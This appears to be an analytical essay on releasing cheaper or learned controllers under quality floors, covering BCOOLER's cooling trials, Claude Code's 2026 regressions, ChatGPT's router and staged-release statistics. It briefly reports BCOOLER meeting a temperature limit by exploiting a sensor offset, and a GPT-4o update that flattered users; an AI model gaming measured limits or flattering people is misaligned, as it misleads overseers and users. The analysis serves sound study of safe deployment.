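*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learning agent that ran the cooling plants at two sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. DeepMind and Google adapted BCOOLER from an earlier controller for Google's data centres, working with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. At both sites the default option was Trane's own controller, a set of hand-written rules for when to switch machines on and what temperatures to aim for.

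Every five minutes BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as the water temperature of each chiller, with the aim of using as little energy as possible. The quality of the cooling entered only through limits. There were 59 limits on the settings themselves, which the agent could always obey because it chose the settings. Another 24 limits applied to sensor readings, for example a rule that the water leaving the plant must stay at or below 45°F. To obey those, the agent had to predict what its choices would do:

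1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed all the limits on settings, most of them close to the current ones.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each limited reading over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded every combination whose prediction, plus a margin for uncertainty, broke a limit on the readings.
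4. In 95% of the steps, it picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5%, it picked at random from the combinations that remained, with a preference for those that might save a lot of energy but on which the networks disagreed.

For an upper limit $u$, a combination survives the third step if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.6°F on average. With a standard deviation of 0.3 the total is 44.9, so the combination stays in. With a standard deviation of 0.6 the total is 45.2, and the agent drops it.

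BCOOLER explored on 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day. Unlike epsilon-greedy exploration, it chose only from combinations that it predicted would be safe. But if the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with the same spread as the ten networks' predictions, a combination that barely passed the safety check would break the limit about 16% of the time. The networks also learned from the same data, so their predictions could agree and still be wrong.

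Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee that the sensor limits would hold, because future readings depend on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs, and because some actions have effects that last for hours or longer. They also considered replacing the limits with penalties, but found it very hard to get people to say how large the penalty for each violation should be. They settled for a rule that keeps readings within the limits if the predictions are right, since the building could tolerate a small amount of violation.

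BCOOLER, the learning agent, also had several safeguards. The building management system checked each action and could modify it. Trane's rules ran the plant until an operator flipped a switch to let BCOOLER take over. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if no combination passed the filter. Either company could also switch the agent off if its choices looked wrong, and Trane then had to switch it on again by hand.

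A plant can have only one controller at a time, so the researchers alternated between BCOOLER and Trane's rules from day to day. Over two weeks, each controller then gets every day of the week once. They left out the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They sorted the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling demand, and compared the two controllers only under similar conditions. (The ticket company has an easier task, since it can send two tickets that arrive in the same minute to different models.)

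Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and about 13% less at the other. An ordinary building might save more, because engineers had tuned Trane's rules while preparing these sites. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that there is less to optimise when machines run near full capacity.

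The savings grew as the trials went on. Luo and colleagues offer three explanations: the agent had more data, the team had fixed faults in the software, and the autumn weather left more room for savings. The effects of these can't be separated in the trials, so the growth may not be due to learning.

Luo and colleagues show how well BCOOLER kept each limit during one of the two trials. It obeyed the limits on readings most of the time, about as often as Trane's default rules did. Both broke some of them. This supports the claim that BCOOLER was about as good as the default, which is weaker than the claim that it met 24 absolute floors. The evidence for the occupants' comfort is indirect, since it consists of readings that stayed within limits that the building managers chose.

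### The people around the agent

Some of the limits turned out to be wrong. The building managers could easily tell when a situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, which left the agent with no permitted action. In other cases, the researchers found that Trane's rules regularly allowed actions that BCOOLER's limits prohibited, so they worked with Trane to relax those limits.

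Each relaxation gave the agent more room to save energy. Relaxing the limit was reasonable because the trusted default was already violating it, but it also means the measured compliance partly reflects the adjustments people made along the way.

The researchers also wrote rules for how many chillers to run, so the agent didn't have to make the hardest decision. No chiller was to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the agent would have needed to predict whether the others could handle the load for that long. The networks chose the remaining settings, which required predicting only 15 minutes ahead. The experiment excluded the order in which the chillers ran because that order can change only every few weeks.

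One finding from BCOOLER applies directly to the ticket company, whose records contain only the strong model's answers. BCOOLER's team had about ten times as much data from Trane's rules as from the agent, but eventually trained only on the agent's data. Trane's rules kept many settings nearly constant, so a network could predict energy use well from the conditions alone. Such a network scores well on old data but can't predict what a different setting would do. Ordinary prediction error did not reveal this problem, which the researchers found by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as engineers expected.

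BCOOLER also learned to work around a faulty sensor. The limit of 45°F applied to the main supply pipe, and a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one on that pipe. The agent set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, and it was one if the main pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor had read 2°F too low instead, the same behaviour would have sent out water that was too warm while the recorded temperature stayed within the limit.

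### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads, writes and runs code in a developer's own files. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published later that April, traces the complaints to three changes. People, not a learning agent, chose all three to save time or computation.

| Change | In effect | What testing found beforehand |
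|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Nothing wrong, despite a bug |
| Instruction to write briefly | April 16 to April 20 | No loss in several weeks of tests |

Anthropic made the first change after users complained that, at high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and that the thinking used up their allowances. Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort would be only slightly worse on most tasks, so it made medium the default and announced this in a dialog inside the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible so that anyone who wanted more reasoning could choose it, but most users stayed on medium. After 34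 days, Anthropic made high effort the default again and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

The tests had shown a small loss of quality, which Anthropic judged acceptable but many users did not. In its account, Anthropic does not say how large the measured loss was or how large a loss it would have accepted. A written minimum would have forced someone to decide the largest acceptable loss before March 4. But it might not have prevented the change if the tests understated what users would notice on difficult work.

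The second change concerned the record of the model's reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that the model can use it to see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper, but the cache expires after an hour without activity, and the next request then has to process everything again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without its earlier reasoning, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also prevented the cache from working, so a change meant to reduce cost may have raised it. Anthropic believes the cache failures are why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

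The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. The line limited the model to 25 words between steps and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During its later investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the new instruction, and Anthropic withdrew it immediately.

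This 3% drop comes from one of several evaluations, so the loss in everyday use could have been larger or smaller. Among many evaluations, a few will usually fall by chance, but this drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Why it took so long

Anthropic began investigating in early March and finished reversing the changes on April 20. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so the complaints described different symptoms and looked like a general decline. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

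The caching bug was especially hard to catch. It went unnoticed through several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and everyday use inside the company, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments further obscured it, one by suppressing it in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user's analysis that appears to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to the analysis, Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but had begun editing almost at once, making more mistakes and needing more correction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (steps such as opening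 a file or running a command).

The logs contain a great deal of data on how the agent behaved, but they come from a limited set of sessions and have no comparison group. Anthropic's explanation also only partly fits the dates, because Laurenzo found that the shift began in late February, before the first of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. He also said that in early February Opus 4.6 had begun setting its own amount of reasoning for each task. We can't tell from the logs which of these explains the earlier part of the decline.

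Nolan quotes a complaint from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found the agent careless even at maximum effort. The lower default can't explain that, but the caching bug may, because it overlapped with the two weeks he was describing.

Users and competitors also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had lowered quality to save it. A company spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades its models to serve demand, and Cherny said that the lower effort was a response to feedback. The motive affects how much customers trust the company, but it matters less for measuring quality, because the loss to the user is the same whether Anthropic wanted to reduce waiting time or computation.

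Anthropic announced several remedies. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and changes that might reduce quality will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. It is also improving its automated code review. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

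None of these remedies addresses a complaint from Reddit users that InfoQ reported. The users said that Claude Code delegates work to Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, more often than people expect, and that only detailed logs show it. One user added that a person at the keyboard notices and corrects poor work, but in an automated process the error may not surface until three tasks later. The ticket queue is closer to the automated process, since no employee reads each reply before it goes out.

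### ChatGPT's automatic switching

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5, launched in August 2025, as a "single auto-switching system". For each question, a router chose between a fast, cheap model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. Paying users could still choose a model themselves.

GPT-5's launch went badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the router had been out of action for part of the day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). This suggests that when the router failed, questions that needed the reasoning model went to the weaker one. If that is right, the system fell back on its cheap option, whereas BCOOLER fell back on the trusted one. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to adjust how the router decided, show users which model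 was answering, and let subscribers keep using the older GPT-4o. Within days OpenAI added manual settings, Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

It is hard to say how much of the anger was about routing, because several things had changed on the same day. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that people also missed older models that they had treated as friends or therapists, and that others didn't find GPT-5 much of an improvement.

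The router raised the cost of serving free users. *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), a report by WIRED, cites Altman's figures that their use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. They could still select reasoning manually. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it made the change "to maximize choice". A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, and WIRED's explanation is that most consumers don't want to wait, even for a better answer.

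The number of daily users is a poor measure of answer quality because it falls when people get tired of waiting, but not necessarily when they believe a quick wrong answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. But users may have been right to prefer speed for casual questions. The published figures don't show whether their answers got worse after the change.

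OpenAI had already tried to save in a narrower, more careful way. In autumn 2025 the router sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. In October OpenAI updated the fast model, reported that it now performed just as well on these conversations, and sent them to that model instead. This follows the pattern of setting a minimum quality for one type of request and using the expensive model until the cheaper one matches it. The release notes don't describe the test, so outsiders can't judge how close the match was.

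OpenAI also reduced the thinking time of the Standard and Light settings in GPT-5.2 on January 10, 2026, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally reduced the thinking time of the Extended setting, which people select when they want more reasoning. OpenAI restored Extended on February 4, 25 days later and one day after making another small cut to Standard. In its notes, OpenAI describes such changes as part of experiments to find the best balance between quality and speed. This approach weighs quality against speed without setting a minimum for quality, so quality can keep falling if users come to value speed more.

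Since then, OpenAI has left more of the choice to users. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) records that automatic switching for paying users became an option in a settings menu in March 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that lets subscribers choose how much thought goes into a response, and a Think button for free users, whose default model is Luna. Users can now do the exploring themselves, but they often can't tell from an answer whether more thought would have improved it. Claude Code's users mostly kept the default, so whoever sets the default still makes most of the decisions.

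### Comparing the three

| | BCOOLER | Claude Code | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the cheaper setting | A learning agent, within limits | Staff | A router and staff |
| Main evidence on quality | 24 limited sensor readings | Internal evaluations, staff use, complaints | Tests and users' preferences |
| Comparison | The default, on alternate days | No group of users kept on the old setting | Experiments, with few published results |
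| Way back | Automatic, or by a switch | Staff reversed each change after 4 to 34 days | Staff corrected the Extended setting after 25 days |

The building's sensors measured the quantities subject to limits every five minutes, so nobody had to wait for occupants to complain to learn that the water was too warm. In Claude Code, the measures in use missed part of the loss, and the complaints that revealed it were hard to interpret. Automatic monitoring can work for software too when it covers the thing that goes wrong. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. A program can count flags, but it gets no such signal when a coding agent reads one file too few before an edit.

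The alternating days mattered as much as the sensors, because a 9% saving would be hard to see in a building's raw energy use, which rises and falls with the weather. User feedback on software also varies for many reasons, and Anthropic did not report keeping any users on the old default while others moved. If it had left a random tenth of its users at high effort, it could have compared the two groups over the same weeks.

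BCOOLER may have done well because of its filter, because of the engineers who watched it, or because cooling plants tolerate mistakes. Comparing it with the software cases doesn't show that limits and a fallback made the difference, because BCOOLER differs from them in almost every respect, including how easy its quality is to measure. Luo and colleagues could not test which parts of their system helped, since that would have meant running two versions side by side for longer than the trials lasted.

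These three cases also can't show how often a cheaper setting does harm, because of how they became public. The cooling trials succeeded and their developers wrote them up, whereas the software changes received attention because users were angry. A company that saves 20% with no loss of quality has little reason to publish the details, and a loss that nobody detects doesn't get reported.

The live trials provide even less evidence about rare, serious failures. BCOOLER controlled each site on alternate days, for at most about 45 days. If such an agent caused a serious failure once a year on average, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 90 days.

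None of the three studies quite tests the kind of agent the ticket company has in mind, one that learns which requests can go to a cheaper language model while keeping quality at or above a stated minimum. The customer-service pilot by Guo and colleagues comes closer, but its audit was too small to show whether quality had fallen.

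## How large should each stage of a release be?

In a phased release, a change first reaches a small random share of cases, and the share grows as evidence accumulates. The ticket company might give the cheap model 1% of its tickets, then 5%, then 10%, while the strong model answers the rest. This is exploration with a cap on exposure, because the small share limits what the lesson can cost. If the strong model resolves 80% of 10,000 tickets a day, a 1% stage can lose at most about 80 resolved tickets a day, even if the cheap model resolves none. (The share limits only how many tickets the new model handles. Whether it advises or decides on each one is a separate choice.)

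Random selection also leaves a comparison group of similar tickets from the same hours, which the Claude Code changes seem to have lacked.

### One loss allowance for the whole release

Many releases follow a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for example, offers to spread an update over seven days. Such a schedule takes no account of how bad the change might be or what the first stages showed. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, instead calculate the size of each stage from a limit on the total loss. The loss is the difference between what the new version achieved for the people who received it and what the old version would have achieved for the same people. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so the method estimates it from the comparison group. It works as follows:

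1. Before the release, choose a loss allowance $B$ and the highest acceptable probability $\delta$ of exceeding it.
2. Divide that probability among the stages. If stage $t$ gets $\Delta_t$, the shares must satisfy $1-\prod_t(1-\Delta_t) \le \delta$.
3. Before each stage, combine any prior knowledge with the results so far into a posterior estimate, meaning an average effect and a standard deviation for it.
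4. Use this estimate to predict the total loss at the end of the stage for a group of $m$ cases, including the loss from earlier stages.
5. Choose the largest $m$ for which the predicted loss exceeds the allowance with probability at most $\Delta_t$. Never go above half the traffic, and if no group is small enough, stop giving anyone the new version.

With a normal approximation, the condition for the first stage is

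$$m\,d + z\sqrt{v\,m + s^2m^2} \le B,$$

where $d$ is the expected number of extra failures per ticket, $s$ is the standard deviation of that estimate, $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a ticket, and $z$ is 2.33 for a probability of 1%. The term $vm$ stands for luck on individual tickets. The term $s^2m^2$ stands for uncertainty about the model itself, and it grows faster because a wrong estimate is wrong for every ticket in the group. Squaring the condition gives a quadratic equation, so the company needs no simulation to solve it.

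Using the default adds to the quality reserve but not to the allowance, so a month of good answers from the strong model doesn't permit a larger trial.

### From 316 tickets to 620

Suppose the company wants at most a 1% chance of more than 50 extra failed tickets in a stage. Both models resolve about 80% of tickets, so each contributes a variance of 0.16, and $v$ is 0.32.

| Estimated effect of the cheap model | Standard deviation | Expected extra failures | Margin for error | Largest group |
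|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 5 points | 6.3 | 43.6 | about 316 tickets |
| −1 point | 2 points | 6.2 | 43.7 | about 620 tickets |

Most of the allowance covers uncertainty. The results of the first 316 tickets reduce the standard deviation from five points to about two, if the company already knows the strong model's rate from a long record. If the estimate also improves to −1 point, the next group can be almost twice as large.

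The figure of 620 is right only if none of the allowance has been used. The first group has probably already led to two or three fewer resolved tickets, though nobody knows the exact number. Counting that uncertain loss, as Li and colleagues do, reduces the second group to about 520. If the 1% has to cover a release of five stages, each stage gets 0.2%, and the first group shrinks from 316 tickets to 254.

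This calculation sets the size of a trial, but it doesn't show that the model is good enough for full release. Once the cheap model answers all 10,000 tickets a day, a drop of one percentage point means 100 more failures every day, and the allowance no longer applies. The company still needs a minimum quality level and enough evidence that the model meets it. The two groups of 316 and 620 tickets don't provide enough evidence, because they total 936 and reliably detecting a drop of three percentage points takes 1,140.

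### How the method performed

Li and colleagues simulated releases of ten stages with 500 users each, an allowance of 500 units and a 5% tolerance. They tried four kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no results and results with frequent extreme values, and ran each 5,000 times. The loss exceeded the allowance in about 1.2% of runs. The method was therefore safer than required, and probably slower than it had to be. (The paper describes the change in these runs as an improvement, but its figures for two of the four cases work out to a loss of one unit per user. An improvement of that size would almost never have used up the allowance.)

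In a fifth case, the effect worsened by one unit at every stage, and the method failed to keep the risk within 5% because it sizes each group from earlier results, which were always better than those of the next stage. In the opposite case, where a change starts out harmful and improves, holding back part of the allowance in the early stages let the release grow faster later.

They also used statistics from a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. LinkedIn's data scientists had set the stages without any allowance, and their schedule roughly matched what the method gives for an allowance of 1,500 units with most of it held back at first. But the change hardly affected the measured outcome, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the method would contain a harmful change.

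Li and colleagues compared their method with a version of Thompson sampling from clinical trials. If $p$ is the probability that the new version is better, it gives the new version a share of

$$\frac{p^c}{p^c+(1-p)^c},$$

where the user chooses $c$. In their simulations a small $c$ started too aggressively, a large $c$ went too slowly, and the losses did not respect the allowance.

In the ticket example, an estimate of −2 points with a standard deviation of 5 gives a 34% chance that the cheap model is better. With $c=1$, the cheap model would get about 3,450 of the day's tickets, and the expected loss of 69 would exceed the allowance. Setting $c$ to 5.3 reduces the first group to 316. But with the second estimate, the same setting reduces the group to about 130, because the chance that the cheap model is better has fallen to 31%. Thompson sampling sends more tickets to the model that is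 more likely to be better, whereas the company wants a cheaper model that is nearly as good.

### LinkedIn's earlier rules

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) set out rules for speed, quality and risk when LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year. Staff had been choosing the stages themselves. In 2015 they used more than 300 different sequences of stages, and the average experiment had four stages of about six days each.

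SQR calculates the risk of a stage by multiplying the relative size of the effect, the share of users affected by the change, and the share of traffic in the stage. For example, a 4% effect on a tenth of users has a risk of 0.2% at half the traffic. Both shares have a minimum, so a very bad change counts as risky even if it reaches few people. A sequential test then picks the largest traffic share, out of 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, whose risk is tolerable. At 50% the two groups are equal in size and the comparison is most precise, so the experiment stays there for at least a week.

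Xu and colleagues argue that keeping a release at a small share of traffic for a long time is not necessarily cautious. A 1% loss of revenue is too small to detect at 10% of traffic, even after two weeks, and over those two weeks the release loses as much revenue as it would in 1.4 days at full exposure. Two days at 50% of traffic are enough to detect the loss, and the release loses only as much as it would in one day at full exposure.

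SQR evaluates each stage separately and sets no limit on the total loss across a release, so a series of tolerable losses can add up. It is also lenient in the early stages. It accepts up to a 20% chance of passing a stage that is too risky but only a 1% chance of stopping a safe one, and if the evidence is still unclear after seven days, it recommends moving up. Xu and colleagues justify this leniency by LinkedIn's ability to identify bad experiments quickly. The ticket company should require evidence that the cheap model is good enough before expanding its use, so it would have to reverse the seven-day default.

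When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, SQR would have expanded 71% of them to half the traffic, in a median of 12 days and about half the time they actually took. This is good evidence on speed but weak evidence on safety, because all 484 had run at 50% for at least a week, so the sample excludes experiments that people stopped early. SQR also counts large improvements as risks, so some of the 29% that it stopped may have been good changes.

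### Staged releases of AI agents

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, releases support agents in stages. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Each version started with 1% of traffic and its share then grew, and the team dropped weak versions based on scores from model judges. Customers' willingness to recommend the service was 37 percentage points higher than with an earlier agent, and the share of requests resolved without a person was 29 points higher.

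Versions with better judge scores before release generally also did better with customers, so screening versions this way can spare customers some bad trials. But Gupta and colleagues report only the gain for each whole version, so we can't tell how many customers the weak versions served badly at the 1% stage. Their agents were also meant to improve on the old system, whereas the ticket company expects its cheap model to be slightly worse.

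Losses can also add up when a company makes many small releases. If each release may lose two percentage points against the version before it, five releases can take the resolution rate from 80% to 70% even though each one passed. To prevent this, Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, checks the abilities that must not decline against a fixed reference version. An agent's proposed update to itself must pass this test on fresh data before a small live trial. Lonkar tested the statistics only in simulation.

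### Where the calculation is too optimistic

Li and colleagues' method assumes that cases are independent. If an outage or a faulty help page could shift the cheap model's results by about five points relative to the strong model's for a whole stage, the second group in the example would shrink from 620 tickets to about 320. Data from earlier stages can't average out such a shift.

The trial can also change the conditions it is measured under. If the cheap model resolves nine points fewer tickets than the strong one, a 1% stage leaves nine extra tickets a day for the staff, and a 50% stage leaves 450. The backlog would slow down help for the comparison group too. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) discusses a related problem in recommendation systems, which adapt to a new algorithm as it gains traffic. It suggests comparing the estimated effect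 at different shares of traffic, including 50%.

Close supervision can have the same result. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends moving from simulations to pilots to full deployment, but warns that the extra human oversight in a pilot may hide problems that appear once that oversight is reduced. For example, one person can read all 100 replies from a 1% stage in a day, but not all 5,000 from a 50% stage.

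A larger test group does not help if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users passed a small live test. Test users liked the update, and OpenAI did not measure flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results. It completed the release in two days, saw the problem two days later, and then took about 24 hours to roll the update back.

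Slow feedback also weakens the method, because the company has to wait for results between stages or size the next group as if it had learned nothing. Waiting is safe only while the default remains good. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 data streams with changing conditions, so the model in use could deteriorate. Each retrained replacement had to pass a two-stage trial. When retraining was cheap, removing the trial improved overall results on 11 of the streams.

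The share of traffic that a fault affects can change after the trial. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault that sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers in August 2025. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed the loss of quality, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

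### Failures that pass every stage

Suppose again that the cheap model wipes one customer's account per 10,000 tickets, and that the company runs it for one day at each of LinkedIn's five shares.

| Share of traffic | Tickets that day | Total so far | Chance of no wiped account so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| 5% | 500 | 600 | 94% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,600 | 85% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 4,100 | 66% |
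| 50% | 5,000 | 9,100 | 40% |

The release has a 40% chance of passing all five stages without wiping an account. After that, the company can expect one wiped account a day. Even if an account is wiped during the trial, it counts as only one of the 50 allowed failures.

The company could count a wiped account as 1,000 ordinary failures. If one ticket in 10,000 led to a wiped account, the true variance per ticket would rise from 0.32 to about 100. But the estimated variance would stay at 0.32 until the first account was wiped, so the formula would keep allowing groups that are too large.

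Sending more traffic to a new release may not expose a failure that needs a particular trigger. In May 2025 Google Cloud released new code region by region. The faulty part never ran during the release because it needed a policy change to activate it, according to the incident report quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. That change came on June 12, two weeks after the release began (Willison, 2025), and customers around the world got errors. To find such a fault, engineers have to trigger it deliberately on a test system. Policy changes, like code, need a phased release.

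For failures that depend on chance, a company can learn more from each test case by measuring how likely the failure was, even when it didn't happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability $p$ for each request and extrapolates from the ten riskiest. The paper found that $-\ln p$ for the riskiest request shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 tickets has a one in 1,000,000 chance of leading to a wiped account, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. The riskiest of 10,000 tickets would then have a chance of about one in 15,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 3,000.

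In tests of whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, but for a deployment set only about twice as large as the test set.

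A factor of ten is a wide margin for the company, since it separates one wiped account a day from one every ten days. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also depend on live requests resembling the test requests, so they wouldn't cover a new kind of ticket. They are most useful before the first stage, when the company can run old tickets through the cheap model in a sandbox and block account deletion if the forecast looks bad.

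## When should advice become binding?

A phased release limits how many tickets a new system handles, but it doesn't determine how much authority the system has over each one. The ticket agent could record which model it would have chosen, recommend a model to a member of staff, or send the ticket directly to the model it chose. The phrase "advisory first, mandatory later" can describe two different changes.

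An agent's recommendations become binding when they take effect without anyone's approval, which gives the agent more freedom. The capability floor can also become binding, and this limits the agent. At first, the system only issues a warning when a choice breaks the floor, and later it blocks the choice. A company that makes the recommendations binding too early exposes customers to mistakes that a person might have stopped. If the company never makes the floor binding, the agent keeps breaking it despite the warnings.

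### Floors that begin as warnings

Administrators of large computer systems already introduce rules in this way. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three levels in Sentinel, a program that checks proposed changes against written rules. The table applies them to a rule that billing disputes must go to the strong model.

| Level | When a choice breaks the rule | In the ticket queue |
|---|---|---|
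| Advisory | The choice goes ahead, with a warning or a log entry | The cheap model answers, and a manager sees the warning |
| Soft mandatory | The choice fails unless someone overrides the rule | The strong model answers unless a manager approves the cheap one |
| Hard mandatory | The choice fails, and the only way round is to remove the rule | The strong model answers |

Rules are advisory by default. The enforcement level is set separately from the rule's text, so the company can tighten enforcement without rewriting the rule. At the soft level, each override also leaves a record of who made it.

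Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, has similar modes for its security rules. According to *Pod Security Admission*, the "enforce" mode rejects software that breaks a rule, "warn" shows the user a message, and "audit" adds a note to the log. An administrator can use all three at once, each with a different strictness. *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends setting the warnings to the level the administrator eventually wants to enforce. If the ticket company plans to enforce a floor three points below the strong model, it would learn little from warnings at five points about how many choices the real floor will block. The guide also suggests leaving the warnings on after enforcement begins, because they can show which permitted settings would fail a newer version of the rules.

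A warning period is useful because rules can be wrong. The limits that building managers wrote for BCOOLER sometimes conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. But a floor that only triggers warnings doesn't make exploration safe, since the agent can go below it while learning. The company can therefore test the floor while the agent only gives advice, when a breach affects customers only if staff follow the bad recommendation. The floor should become binding no later than the agent's choices do.

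### Why many rules never get past the warning

Rules for handling forged email often stay advisory. DMARC is a standard that helps stop people from sending email under a forged address. The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes an instruction for messages that fail an authentication check. The instruction can be "none" (take no action), "quarantine" (treat as spam) or "reject". The owner can also request reports on the failures. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with "none" and reports, because a mistake in the owner's own settings can make genuine messages fail. Once the owner has fixed any such mistakes, they should change the instruction to "reject".

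Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 54,961 had a valid record, and 51.2% of those records gave recipients no protection. In 15.5% of the records, the owner hadn't requested reports either, so these domains collected no evidence that would help them start blocking. Another 19,625 domains had the recommended starting configuration. Eight months later, 968 of these had reached the recommended final configuration and 1,257 had moved to quarantine, about 11% in total. Some domains weakened their policies, including 73 that moved from full rejection to reports alone.

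In an article that the Internet Society also published, Artem Berezin found much the same in a larger set of 458,467 domains. Only 46.9% enforced quarantine or rejection on all failing messages, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. Berezin traces the growth in DMARC records to 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require them from bulk senders. Both companies accepted a policy of "none" as a start and did not require domain owners to progress to enforcement, and many domains went no further.

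Neither count records why individual owners stopped. Incentives probably play a part, because an owner who rejects genuine mail suffers at once, whereas forged mail mostly harms the people who receive it. The ticket company has similar incentives, because blocking the cheap model immediately reduces its savings, while customers bear most of the harm if falling below the quality floor only triggers a warning.

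### Google's data centres

Google's data centre cooling system is an example of advice that became binding. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory version. DeepMind and Google trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used by its computers. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check that a recommended action would keep the data centre within its operating limits.

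In a live test, the system reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%. Evans and Gao published a graph of a typical test day. The building's energy overhead dropped when the recommendations were turned on and rose again when they were turned off. The graph compares the system directly with the default, although one day at one site is limited evidence.

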